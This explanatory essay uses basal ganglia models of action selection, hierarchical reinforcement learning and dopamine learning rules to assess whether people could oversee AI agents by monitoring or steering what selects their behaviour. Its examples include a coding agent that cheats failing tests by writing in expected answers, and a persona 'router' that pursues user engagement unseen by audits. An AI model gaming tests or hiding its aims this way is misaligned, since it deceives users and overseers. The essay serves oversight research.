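# Action selection and action execution: what basal ganglia models suggest about overseeing trained AI agents

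## Selecting an action, executing it, and the argument for oversight

Action selection is the process by which an animal, a person or a machine chooses one of several available behaviours at a given moment. Action execution is the process of carrying out the chosen behaviour step by step. The two usually occur together, but one can change while the other stays the same. Someone who rolled cigarettes for twenty years and then quit smoking can generally still roll one well, but no longer does so when they have a free minute after lunch. If they relapse, they don't have to relearn the movements.

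In a long-standing family of neuroscience models, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select actions and other circuits execute them. In these models, reward mostly changes how actions are selected. Trained AI models might be organised similarly. If so, people could oversee a model by monitoring or adjusting whatever selects its behaviour, without removing its dangerous skills. This would be useful because dangerous skills overlap with useful ones. For example, a model needs much of the same knowledge to defend a computer system as to break into one.

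Here, a *program* is a reusable behaviour that a system can call as a unit, such as a mouse's grooming sequence or a language model's routine for checking a calculation. The *selector* is whatever part or process of a system selects which program to run. It can span several components, and in some systems it may be only a tendency spread through the whole network. *Capability* means what a system can do under some input or after modest further training, whether or not it normally does it. This definition is deliberately broad. A model has the capability to write malware even if it refuses direct requests and complies only when the user presents the request as fiction, or only after an afternoon of retraining.

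### The two factors in a policy

Reinforcement learning is training that makes behaviour more or less likely according to the reward that follows it. Its practitioners describe an agent by its policy, written π(a | s): the probability that the agent takes action a when it is in state s. In hierarchical reinforcement learning they split that policy in two. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes the split as a library of sub-policies plus a mechanism for invoking them. With o standing for a program, the whole policy becomes a sum:

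π(a | s) = Σₒ μ(o | s) · π(a | s, o)

The selection term, μ(o | s), is the probability of selecting program o in state s. The execution term, π(a | s, o), is the probability that program o, once selected, produces action a in state s. The formula sums over programs because more than one program can produce the same action. Researchers in this field call a program an "option". *Reinforcement Learning with Options and State Representation* (2024) contains the same equation and calls the selection term the "gating policy".

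Training can change the selection term, the execution term or both, and an observer who sees only results may be unable to tell which. Suppose a coding agent with a failing test can either fix the bug or cheat by writing in the answer the test expects. If it selects cheating 30% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, it gets away with a fake repair in 27% of cases. Training could reduce this to 2.7% by cutting the selection rate alone to 3%, or by cutting the success rate alone to 9%. A log of successful cheats would look the same either way. But if a user then finds a prompt that makes the agent select cheating every time, the agent will succeed in 90% of cases if training changed its selection, but only 9% if training changed its execution.

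Nothing in the algebra favours selection. When reward makes an action more likely, the direction of the change is

∇ log π(a | s) = Σₒ p(o | s, a) · [∇ log μ(o | s) + ∇ log π(a | s, o)]

where p(o | s, a) is the probability that program o was behind the action. Each program receives credit in proportion to that probability, and the credit goes to both terms: select this program more often, and produce this action more reliably within it. If reinforcement mainly changes selection in some system, the reason must lie in what the system had already learned, how its designers built it, or how long the training lasted. Prior learning is the easiest of these to see. A program that already produces the right action almost every time has almost no room to improve, so in the usual kinds of network nearly all of the change lands on selection. A program that still fumbles has plenty of room.

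The formula covers a single step, but real programs last longer. The full definition of an option therefore adds a rule for where the option may start and a probability that it ends in each state. *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning* (2020) separates policies whose high-level controller chooses again at every step from policies in which a choice can persist. Persistence is greatest in call-and-return, where the agent picks a program and runs it until it terminates. *Discovering Temporal Structure* points out that hundreds of small steps may then reduce to a handful of decisions, which leaves an overseer far fewer moments to check. If the agent reselects at every step, the overseer gets no such reduction, because the agent could switch to something else at any step.

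The overview also names oversight as a possible benefit. People can make little sense of the forces at a robot's joints, but they can follow "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor", and can step in if the plan is wrong. Hierarchy also takes away some flexibility. A ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push, which a policy built from small movements might have opened. Primitive actions alone are always enough to express an optimal policy, so good performance is no evidence that an agent has a selector and a library of programs. Designers of hierarchical agents build in these two factors or run an algorithm to find them. Language models come with no such labels, and one can divide the same model into programs in several ways.

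### The argument in four premises

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text from a very large collection. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on behaviour. *Persona selection model*, a plain-language page by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes post-training as promoting helpful and knowledgeable responses and suppressing ineffective or harmful ones. Reinforcement learning is a large part of post-training.

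To look inside such a model, overseers work with its *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property, such as an intended action, from those numbers. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. In terms of the formula, a probe for selection would estimate which program is running, and a steering vector for selection would shift μ(o | s) without changing the programs.

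The argument for overseeing selection then runs as follows.

1. Selection and execution are separable.
2. Reinforcement mainly changes selection.
3. The selector is simpler than the programs, or easier to locate.
4. Controlling selection is enough to prevent harm.

Therefore, monitoring or editing selection is a more tractable route to oversight than editing capabilities.

This argument is a reconstruction from several writers who were working on different problems, and none of them states all four premises together.

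The argument for oversight depends on separability, because if changing what a model selects also changes how well it performs, an overseer cannot edit selection on its own. The argument does not strictly require the claim that reward only reshuffles existing programs, since an overseer could edit selection even while the programs were changing. But if that claim is true, researchers can list the dangerous programs in the base model and expect the list to hold. If reward also builds new programs, the list goes out of date during training, perhaps just as the model becomes most capable.

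The "or" in premise 3 matters because a selector could be simple but so scattered across a network that nobody can find it. It could also be complicated but sit in one place, where a probe might read its output even if nobody understands how the selector produces it. Monitoring requires only a readable output, while editing also requires knowing what else the edit will disturb.

Controlling selection is the most demanding of the four, and it depends on facts outside the model. A program that every overseer would approve, such as tidying a folder, can do harm if the execution goes wrong. Someone who obtains a copy of the model can undo whatever the overseers did to its selection. However, the conclusion requires only that overseeing selection be easier than finding and removing capabilities one by one.

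### Selectors, sources of reward and planners

Several people have proposed governing an AI system through one small part of it. They had different parts in mind, and the effect of an edit would depend on which part was changed.

| Part | What it does | What follows from editing it |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | Settles which available behaviour goes ahead now | Behaviour changes at once, and the skills remain |
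| Source of reward | Scores outcomes, which drives learning | Behaviour changes only as the system learns from the new scores |
| Planner | Works out what would follow from possible actions and proposes a course | The proposals change, and the selector still determines whether the system acts on them |

One component can fill more than one of these roles. For example, many reinforcement learning systems have a *critic*, which learns to predict future reward. During training, the critic supplies a learning signal to the *actor*, the part that produces actions, and so functions like a source of reward. If the system also uses the critic's predictions to choose actions, the critic takes part in selection too.

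Seth Herd, who modelled brain systems for two decades before turning to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), has come closest to the general argument. He calls the parts of a mind or an AI that bear most directly on its pursuit of goals the "steering subsystem", and holds that aligning this subsystem is somewhat simpler than aligning the whole system. His example in *Human preferences as RL critic values* is the critic of a system that has already learned a great deal and is still under human control. The operators prompt the system to think about human flourishing, then strengthen the connections to the critic from whatever representations are active at that moment. From then on, the critic gives high scores to plans that lead towards flourishing. Its output would also indicate how strongly the system will pursue whatever it is considering.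 Herd acknowledges that people would still have to decide which goals to install, find the right representations, and keep the values from drifting afterwards.

A reader of the post objected that a person's reward circuitry would respond very strongly to heroin, yet most people do not want it. The reader attributed this unwillingness to what the actor had learned over a lifetime, so anyone who studied the reward circuitry alone would get the person's values wrong. Herd replied that the critic had trained the actor in the first place, and that it also scores the consequences a person imagines before deciding. He granted, though, that the actor controls a good deal of behaviour, and that in habitual action the critic may play no part until the action is over. This concession is a serious problem for overseeing selection through the critic, because habits run without a fresh evaluation.

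In his January 2024 essay *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, Herd makes a claim closer to premise 2. He writes that the brain seems to do its "heavy lifting" through predictive learning in the cortex, while reinforcement learning in deeper areas selects actions and goals from what the cortex has learned. He thinks neuroscientists nearly agree on this, but he is unsure because they are rarely polled and are often contrarians. He concludes that people should let an AI system learn rich representations by any method that works and then select its goals from among them, which he expects to be more reliable than trying to create goals through reward. He also warns that a representation's practical meaning shifts if any part of the network keeps learning, so a goal selected once may not keep the same meaning.

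Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, also uses the phrase "steering subsystem", but with a different meaning from Herd's. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes his division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, made up mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little of use at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, with contributions from regions such as the pallidum. It is mostly fixed by heredity, and it chiefly supplies reward signals, though it also runs innate reflexes. The striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, therefore belongs to Byrnes's learning subsystem. Applying his definition of "steering subsystem" to Herd's claim would turn it into a thesis about innate drives, which Herd is not defending.

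The two also describe the role of the basal ganglia differently. Byrnes expects the striatum to house circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which act as a critic by learning to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, including how much reward it will assign to the current thought. The more usual view is that the basal ganglia are the actor. Herd regards the disagreement as one of terminology, but it matters somewhat for oversight. A probe based on Byrnes's account would be built to detect an evaluation of one thought, while a probe based on the actor account would be built to detect a choice among several actions.

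In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, which Herd endorses, Byrnes proposes a single edit that attaches positive valence, roughly a sense that a thought is worth pursuing, to the system's concept of human flourishing. "AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can do. The plan rests on his account of deciding, in which one thinks a thought, notices its valence, and repeats. The learner supplies the thoughts and the valence determines which of them last, so neither subsystem selects by itself. The edit would most obviously fail if the activations stood for something adjacent, such as a person saying the words "human flourishing". Byrnes expects general intelligence to come from brain-like systems with an architecture unlike that of language models. As Asterisk notes, developers do not train language models in this way, and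 if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, his picture of the brain may have little bearing on AI safety.

John Wentworth's version, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, depends on two assumptions. The first is that a trained system contains a general-purpose planner, a search process that finds ways to reach whatever target it is given. The second is that the system represents the things people care about in a form researchers can identify. If both hold, researchers with good enough tools for reading networks could locate the search process and the representation of what people care about, then use that representation as the search target. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search" and accepts that either assumption could fail.

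Readers questioned Wentworth about how much the search contributes. One argued that a model might choose the best of ten plans, or a million, after most of the work had gone into producing them. Another pointed out that if the chess engine Stockfish were told to keep as many pawns as possible, its knowledge of which moves tend to win and its tables of solved endgames would lose their value. Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment and serve any goal within it, as straight-line distance helps with every route through a maze, and that people take on unfamiliar tasks at work all the time. The chess example counts against separability because it describes skills that developed around one purpose. It is a weaker objection to an overseer who only wants to stop a harmful program from running, since blocking a move is easier than teaching the engine a new game.

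Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the closest argument about language models in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They also consider the possibility that the model develops a "router" during post-training, a mechanism that selects which persona the model enacts. They imagine a model whose personas have superhuman intelligence and whose router does simple pattern-matching. Premise 3 would hold in a strong form for such a model.

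Their example also shows why the selector would need oversight. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users engaged. A router could learn to switch personas until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if no persona had that aim, and an auditor who examined the personas one at a time would find nothing wrong. Marks and colleagues expect such a router's aims to be easy to predict from its training, but doubt it would work well in situations far from that training. They place this possibility between two others, one in which the network has alien goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant, and one in which all goal-directed behaviour comes from the personas. They do not claim to know which of the three is right.

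## How the basal ganglia are thought to select actions

In the 1990s, neuroscientists proposed that the vertebrate brain has something like this router. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, started from what they call the selection problem, which arises when several systems compete for a resource they cannot all use at once. In an animal, that resource is mainly the body. For example, the circuits that detect food and those that detect predators both act through the same legs.

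Their example is a simplified animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time. The urgency of each option, which they call its *salience*, depends on both the outside world, such as whether food is in view, and the animal's own state, such as its energy reserves. The animal should stop eating to drink once thirst becomes more pressing than hunger, and even a faint sign of a predator should interrupt either activity. It should also stop an action that has achieved its purpose or is making no progress.

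### Why a central switch might help

The competing systems could select an action without a central switch if each one inhibited all the others, so that the most active suppressed the rest. This would take n(n − 1) connections for n systems, and adding another system would take 2n more. With a central switch, each system needs only one connection to the switch and one back, or 2n in total. For 20 systems, that is 40 connections instead of 380, and a twenty-first system would add 2 instead of 40.

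Redgrave and colleagues also argue that dedicated circuitry for selection has the advantage of modularity. Evolution can then improve the way an animal feeds without disturbing its choice between feeding and fleeing. If selection instead emerges from interactions across a whole network, a change that improves something else may accidentally alter how the animal selects actions.

Networks of the second kind exist in some invertebrates, where a small change in input switches the animal from one behaviour to another, and researchers cannot easily tell the components that do the switching from those that control the movement. Redgrave and colleagues expect much of the selection in vertebrate brains to work this way too. They claim only that the basal ganglia arbitrate between systems that lie far apart in the brain, and they say explicitly that selection also happens elsewhere.

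A central switch would have to compare the competitors on a common scale and select the one with the strongest support. A competitor with only a slight edge should still win quickly and outright, which Redgrave and colleagues call clean switching. The losers should not distort the winner's movements, since an animal that half flees while it drinks does neither well. The switch also needs some persistence, or an animal that was about equally hungry and thirsty would take a bite, become slightly more thirsty than hungry, take a sip, and keep alternating. But with persistence, a challenger with only a slight edge over the current action will lose.

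A single switch may not be enough, because people can perform two actions at once when the actions use separate resources, such as the legs for walking and the jaws for chewing gum. Redgrave and colleagues therefore suggest a hierarchy in which the top level selects a general course of action, such as finding food, the middle level selects actions that serve it, and the bottom level selects movements. Copies of one standard circuit could make the selection at every level.

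### The programs

Many of the motor programs an animal selects among are in the spinal cord and the brainstem, which joins the spinal cord to the brain. *Mechanisms for selection of basic motor programs* (Grillner, Hellgren and colleagues, 2005) describes them as a toolbox. A chick can walk and peck up grain soon after it hatches, so it cannot have learned these skills by trial and error.

Walking shows how much a motor program can contain. Networks in the spinal cord produce the sequence of muscle contractions in each step, and command centres in the brainstem turn these networks on. When researchers stimulate one of these centres in a mammal, the animal starts to walk, and stronger stimulation makes it trot and then gallop. Stimulating the same region in a fish makes it swim. The experimenter varies only the strength of the stimulation, and the circuits below determine what each muscle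 does.

The programs for posture control the muscle tone that holds the body up. The programs for eye movement are arranged as a map in the superior colliculus, a structure at the top of the brainstem. Each site on the map produces a rapid eye movement of a particular direction and size. Selecting a site specifies most of the movement, whereas selecting "walk" leaves nearly all the details of the movement undecided. How much a selector determines therefore depends on how finely the system divides its behaviour into programs.

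Grillner and colleagues stress that the walking program is only a template. Other signals set the speed, steer the animal and place its feet on rough ground, and some of these come from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. But cats that lost their cortex at birth still move gracefully, search for food and feel with their forelimbs for a way down from a platform. Something below the cortex must choose among the programs as well as run them, and Grillner and colleagues consider the basal ganglia by far the most likely candidate.

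### Releasing one action

The circuit works mainly by removing inhibition. In the standard account, it does so as follows.

1. The output nuclei of the basal ganglia inhibit the motor centres by default. Their neurons fire constantly, at about 90 times a second by Grillner and colleagues' figure, and this blocks every program.
2. Bids for action reach the striatum from the cortex and from the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain. Many of these bids seem to be copies of commands that are already on their way to the motor circuits. Striatal neurons are nearly silent at rest and respond only to strong combined input, so weak bids go no further.
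3. Striatal neurons that do respond inhibit a small group of output neurons through the direct pathway. When that group falls quiet, the motor centre it was blocking is free to act. This is *disinhibition*.
4. The bids also reach the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that excites the output neurons across the board. This strengthens the inhibition on all the actions, and only an action with strong focused support from the striatum overcomes it.

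The indirect pathway, a second route from the striatum, increases output activity, which helps suppress or end actions. Dopamine, a chemical signal best known for its role in learning from reward, strengthens the direct pathway and weakens the indirect one.

Disinhibition lets a command through but does not generate it. Redgrave and colleagues cite experiments in which drugs kept the inhibition switched off in rats. The animals could not resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and biting it, yet they coordinated their heads and mouths without difficulty. The circuits that guided the bite must therefore lie outside the basal ganglia. However, biting at a touch is innate, and learned skills might depend on the basal ganglia in other ways.

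### Salience as a single number

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001), in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia*, expressed this account as a mathematical model. Each action in the model has its own channel, a chain of neuron groups running through the circuit, and a single number, its salience, represents how strongly the action competes for selection. The channel with the largest salience produces the smallest output. Because the output is inhibitory, the action with the smallest output goes ahead.

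A simplified example shows the arithmetic. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the published model. Suppose that

inhibition on action i = 0.2 + 0.5 × (sum of all saliences) − 1.25 × (salience of action i)

and that the circuit releases any action whose inhibition is below 0.1. The 0.2 is the resting inhibition, which is enough to block everything when there are no bids. The second term stands for the diffuse excitation from the subthalamic nucleus, and the third for the focused inhibition from the striatum.

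| Action | Salience at first | Inhibition at first | Salience later | Inhibition later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 (released) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.9 | 0.075 (released) |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.3 | 0.825 |

Only the salience of action 2 has changed, from 0.5 to 0.9. The increase adds to the diffuse excitation, which stops action 1 even though its bid is as strong as before. It also adds to the focused inhibition in the channel for action 2, which releases that action. Humphries and Gurney (2021) explain switching in the same way in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, a look back at the 2001 model. The switch changes μ(o | s) in the policy formula but leaves the programs, π(a | s, o), the same.

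The invented formula switches poorly between actions of similar salience. As the salience of action 2 rises, action 1 stops when that salience reaches 0.7, but action 2 does not start until about 0.87, so the animal does nothing in between. A later extension of the 2001 model handles such cases better by adding loops through the thalamus and cortex, so that a released action strengthens its own bid. The formula also fails when many actions compete. Ten more bids of 0.2 each would add 1 to the inhibition on every action, which would block even action 1 in the first case. The 2001 model avoids this through negative feedback. The subthalamic nucleus excites the globus pallidus, which inhibits it in return, so the diffuse excitation does not grow out of control as bids accumulate.

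The model's selector is far simpler than a program for walking, which seems to support premise 3, but it can be simple only because the salience values are computed elsewhere. An animal needs perception, memory and a good deal of experience to rank a rustle in the grass above an empty stomach, and the 2001 model takes the result as its input. An overseer might be able to monitor an agent using the salience values alone. Lowering one value would also stop an action now, but to prevent that action in every situation, the overseer would have to change whatever computes the value.

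### The model in robots

Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, built the extended model into a small wheeled robot with a gripper to test whether it could control a body with noisy sensors. They based the robot's task on the behaviour of a hungry rat in an unfamiliar arena. The robot had five programs: seeking a wall, following a wall, seeking a cylinder, picking it up and putting it down. Hand-tuned weights converted the robot's sensor readings and simulated hunger and fear into salience.

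The robot selected actions effectively under a wide range of conditions. It kept to the walls at first, then fetched cylinders that stood in for food and carried them to sheltered corners. When several actions had high salience at once, its behaviour sometimes became disorganised in ways that resembled the behaviour of animals in conflict.

In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024) then varied the model's dopamine level, which affects how readily the circuit releases actions. At intermediate levels, the circuit fully released one action and blocked the rest in 89–95% of time steps, and the robot completed its task in all 30 trials. At low levels the robot moved slowly or not at all, and at high levels losing actions also influenced its movements. Without a body, the same circuit selected one action this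 cleanly in only 73–81% of tests at intermediate levels. Those tests covered every combination of two bids, while the robot rarely faced several very strong bids at once. In the bodiless tests, when persistence was strongest, a competing action needed 176% of the current action's salience to take over.

Selection and execution were not fully independent in this robot. The gate was graded, so a partly released action ran at reduced strength. Mistakes in execution also affected later selections. At low dopamine levels, the robot often failed to raise its arm after picking up a cylinder. It then detected the arm as an obstacle and circled slowly until the trial ended. At high dopamine levels, commands from losing actions leaked through and pushed the robot off course while it was following a wall. Once it lost contact with the wall, the salience of wall-following dropped. It switched to foraging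 after about 32 seconds on average, compared with 45 seconds in a version that completely suppressed losing actions. To predict either outcome, someone would have needed to know how the robot moved as well as how its selector worked.

Other robot models use different programs. *A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control* (2026) describes a simulated robot that walks, stops to draw a figure 8, retracts its arm and walks on. The circuit releases walking while still suppressing drawing, and a reaching task could easily replace the drawing. Such a substitution is to be expected if Redgrave and colleagues' argument from modularity is right.

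Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, gave one channel of the basal ganglia circuit to a neural network that had evolved over 150 simulated generations. Two robots had to find a feeding zone that they could detect only by driving over it. In a separate test with two evenly matched, noisy bids, the circuit changed actions twice in 1,000 steps, while a rule that always took the larger bid changed 500 times. But the robots spent at most 37% of their time on the food with the circuit, compared with about 59% when the network controlled them alone.

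The main problem seems to have been the other channels, which held fixed reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles. In one version, these reflexes took over in about a third of time steps and interrupted the network's search. When Montes-Gonzalez let the selection priorities evolve as well, the avoidance reflex became weaker in all three runs. Even a good selection circuit could not make up for unsuitable behaviors. He did not test a circuit that selects among several learned programs, which would be closer to a trained AI model.

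These experiments provide good evidence that the circuit can select actions, but much less evidence about whether selection and execution become separate in a system that learned both, because the designers wrote most of the programs as separate units.

### Late selection

Coizet and Ambroggi (2024), in *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection*, say it is widely accepted that the basal ganglia take part in selecting actions. They also note that the basic design of the basal ganglia has changed little since the lineages of lampreys and mammals split about 500 million years ago. Neuroscientists agree less about where the choice becomes final.

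*Basal ganglia*, a chapter of the online textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends *late selection*. On this view, the basal ganglia send out many graded signals in parallel, each making some movement more or less likely. Motor circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord combine these signals with their other inputs and determine what the animal does. An action may go ahead despite considerable opposition from the indirect pathway.

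In the worked example, inhibition is at first 0 for action 1 and 0.375 for action 2, so on the early-selection view action 1 has won. But suppose each motor centre subtracts this inhibition from a command that reaches it directly, and the stronger result wins. If the direct commands are 0.3 for action 1 and 0.9 for action 2, the results are 0.3 and 0.525, so action 2 goes ahead, although someone reading only the output of the basal ganglia would have predicted action 1.

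Recordings give late selection some support. Neurons linked to the same action become active in both the direct and indirect pathways around the time of that action. If the direct pathway simply promoted the winning action while the indirect pathway suppressed the losers, those neurons should be active in only one pathway. Many striatal neurons also fire up to about a second after a movement has begun, which is too late to have started it. Some output neurons even appear to track details of movement, such as the position of a mouse's head. These findings don't show that the two pathways do the same job, since stimulating the direct pathway promotes action and stimulating the indirect pathway suppresses it.

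Computational Cognitive Neuroscience also objects that inhibition between striatal neurons is too sparse and weak to produce a clear winner. This is a problem for models in which actions compete inside the striatum, but the 2001 model settles the competition at the output nuclei and does not need those connections. The subthalamic nucleus provides a better test, because the 2001 model needs it to stay active in proportion to the bids, while the textbook's own model needs a brief burst followed by a pause. The textbook allows that different cells may produce the two patterns. Humphries and Gurney concede that the 2001 model was flawed from the outset but defend it as useful.

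Both accounts could be correct at different levels. According to the textbook, the parts of the striatum concerned with movement behave in a graded way, while those concerned with goals seem to make more discrete choices. In one experiment, rats ran through a T-shaped maze in which a sound partway along indicated which way to turn for food. Some neurons in the goal-related part of the striatum fired at the click that announced each trial, and others fired around the time of the reward, but neither group responded to the sound. The textbook interprets this to mean that the rats adopted a plan at the click, to follow the sound to the food, and that turning was part of carrying it out. If so, recording these neurons at the junction would reveal little about which way a rat was about to turn.

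## How reinforcement changes which action is selected

The 2001 model and the robot that Prescott and colleagues built from it did not learn salience, but an animal has to learn much of it from the results of its actions. In most accounts, this learning happens at the synapses, or connections, that carry signals from the cortex to the striatum, and dopamine controls it.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

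A *reward prediction error* is the reward an animal receives minus the reward it expected. If a monkey gets juice on half of all trials, its expectation settles near 0.5, so getting juice produces an error of +0.5 and getting none produces an error of −0.5. If the monkey gets juice on every trial, the error shrinks to zero and learning stops.

Psychologists had evidence that surprise drives learning well before anyone connected it with dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe how Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a new cue alongside it. The rats did not learn about the new cue, although the outcome followed it just as reliably. Computer scientists later extended the idea to continuous time. Each situation s has a value V(s), the future reward the learner expects from it, and the error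 at each moment is

δ = r + V(current situation) − V(previous situation)

where r is the reward at that moment. (The full version gives distant rewards less weight.) A cue that announces juice produces a positive error when it appears, because the monkey's prospects have just improved. The juice itself then produces none.

In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that dopamine neurons in macaques behave almost exactly this way. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue for one, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not react to a fully expected reward. Steinberg and colleagues later repeated Kamin's procedure but used light to stimulate the rats' dopamine neurons. These rats did learn about the extra cue, which is good evidence that dopamine causes learning rather than merely accompanying it.

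The match is not perfect. Dudhabhate and Costa note that it is closest for neurons that project to the ventral striatum, whereas most models place the selection of movements in the dorsal striatum. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no reward value. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that dopamine responses to a reward cue emerged after about 25 trials without the reward, but dips at the missing reward took about 107. That delay favours a rival theory in which animals work backwards from a reward to whatever preceded it. The learning rule below requires only that dopamine rise after good outcomes and fall after bad ones, so it could still hold if the theory changed.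 But if the dips do develop this late, learning from missing rewards through dopamine dips would be slow.

### The three-factor rule

Dopamine spreads widely through the striatum, so something else must determine which synapses it changes. In the *three-factor rule*, a synapse changes only if its input neuron was active, its output neuron was active and dopamine then departed from its usual level:

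Δw = η · f(δ) · y · x

Here w is the strength of the synapse, x the activity of the cortical neuron, y the activity of the striatal neuron and η the learning rate. The function f(δ) describes how the synapse responds to dopamine. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes the biology for the direct pathway. An unexpected reward releases dopamine, which binds to D1 receptors and sets off a chain of reactions inside the cell that strengthens whichever inputs were active just beforehand.

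Neurons of the indirect pathway carry a different receptor, D2, and follow the opposite rule, so their active synapses grow stronger when dopamine falls. This seems sensible for a pathway that suppresses actions, because the animal would learn what to do from reward and what to avoid from punishment.

### Why the standard model learns wrongly from punishment

*Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025) showed that the arrangement fails when combined with the usual picture of which neurons are active. In that picture, described in *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic* (Dunovan and Verstynen, 2016), the cortex activates the direct-pathway neurons of the chosen action and, at the same time, the indirect-pathway neurons of its competitors.

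Suppose a mouse presses the left of two levers and gets a puff of air in the face. The neurons that promote "left" and the neurons that suppress "right" were both active, and dopamine falls after the puff. The rule weakens the inputs to the neurons that promote "left", as it should. But it also strengthens the inputs to the neurons that suppress "right", because these are indirect-pathway neurons and they were active. Next time the mouse will be more reluctant to press the right lever, which had nothing to do with the puff.

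In simulations by Lindsey and colleagues, a system of this kind learned to match two cues with two actions when it was rewarded for correct choices, but not when it was only punished for errors. In a simpler task with a single action to perform or withhold, it learned the wrong behaviour when punished for withholding. The problem would disappear if the indirect pathway learned very slowly, but experiments suggest that this pathway contributes substantially to learning. Earlier models avoided the problem by updating only the synapses of the chosen action, but included no mechanism by which the striatum could do this.

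### A copy of the executed action

The derivation is short. Let D be the activity of the direct-pathway neuron for an action and I the activity of its indirect-pathway neuron. The *net promotion* of the action is D − I, and a higher value makes the action more likely. In the simplest case, each neuron's response to the cortex is its synaptic strength times the input x, and f(δ) is δ for the direct pathway and −δ for the indirect pathway. The two synapses then change by

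Δw(direct) = η · δ · D · x

Δw(indirect) = −η · δ · I · x

Multiplying each change by x gives the change in the neuron's response to the same input. Subtracting the second from the first gives

Δ(D − I) = η · δ · (D + I) · x²

The two minus signs cancel, so the difference becomes a sum. Net promotion determines what the animal does, but the change in net promotion depends on dopamine times the total activity of the two neurons. The striatum can learn that an action was bad only if both of that action's neurons, including the one that opposes the action, are active when dopamine falls.

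Lindsey and colleagues therefore propose that once an action is under way, a copy of the command, called an *efference copy*, returns to the striatum and excites both of its neurons. The table shows the calculation for one punishment with a learning rate of 0.1, δ = −1 and x = 1, assuming that the copy adds 1 to each neuron's activity.

| Activity when dopamine falls | Action | D | I | D + I | Change in net promotion |
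|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pattern | Chosen | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Standard pattern | Unchosen | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| With the copy | Chosen | 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.3 |
| With the copy | Unchosen | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |

In the standard pattern, the net promotion of both actions falls by the same amount, so the animal's preference between them does not change. With the copy, the punished action's net promotion falls by 0.2 relative to the other action's. Lindsey and colleagues set the odds of choosing one action over another to e raised to 10 times the difference in their net promotion. If the two actions started with equal net promotion, a single punishment would cut the chance of repeating the mistake from 50% to about 12%.

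The standard pattern does even worse if, as some evidence suggests, rises in dopamine affect only the direct pathway and falls affect only the indirect pathway. The punished action then does not change while its rival drops by 0.1, so the chance of repeating the mistake rises from 50% to about 73%. Under that rule, a copy of size 1 would only make the two actions equally likely, and a larger copy would be needed to make the mistake less likely.

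The copy does not change the choice, because adding the same amount to D and I leaves D − I unchanged. The striatum can therefore select and learn at the same time through the same neurons. In simulations, the model learned a two-choice task from reward or punishment in about ten trials. Lindsey and colleagues found that it also learned correctly with 1,000 neurons in each pathway and ten actions, each spread over many neurons.

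The rule also determines how much learning in one situation affects action selection in another. If the cortex represents a second situation with inputs x′, the change in net promotion there depends on the overlap between x and x′. For example, if one situation activates cortical neurons 1 and 2 and another activates neurons 2 and 3, half of what the animal learns in the first will carry over to the second. None of it will carry over to a situation that activates only neuron 3. An animal could therefore completely stop doing an action in the place where it was punished but keep doing it elsewhere.

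All of this learning changes the selection term of the policy formula, μ(o | s). This is not independent evidence that reinforcement mainly changes selection, because the model has a fixed list of actions and learning occurs only at the synapses that determine the choice among them.

### Recordings from mice

Both pathways are active together around the start of a movement, which Dunovan and Verstynen took as support for the standard pattern. But a measure of total activity cannot show which action the active indirect-pathway neurons oppose. They could just as well be opposing the action the animal is performing.

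Lindsey and colleagues tested their model on existing recordings of mice moving freely around a circular arena, with no task and no reward. Software divided the behaviour into short, repeated movements called syllables, and 62 of these occurred often enough to analyse. In ten mice, optical fibres measured the overall activity of each pathway. Direct-pathway activity correlated more strongly with indirect-pathway activity shortly afterwards than shortly before. The model predicts this lag because the direct pathway first helps to start an action, and the copy then excites both pathways.

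A more specific test used recordings from 653 direct-pathway and 794 indirect-pathway neurons, most of them from mice in which only one type was visible. For each syllable, the researchers found the pattern of activity that rose most while the mouse performed it. Just before the syllable began, that pattern was above baseline in the direct pathway and below baseline in the indirect pathway. During the syllable, it rose in both pathways. It changed little in either pathway around the start of other syllables. Four mice in which the researchers could record both types at once showed the same sequence.

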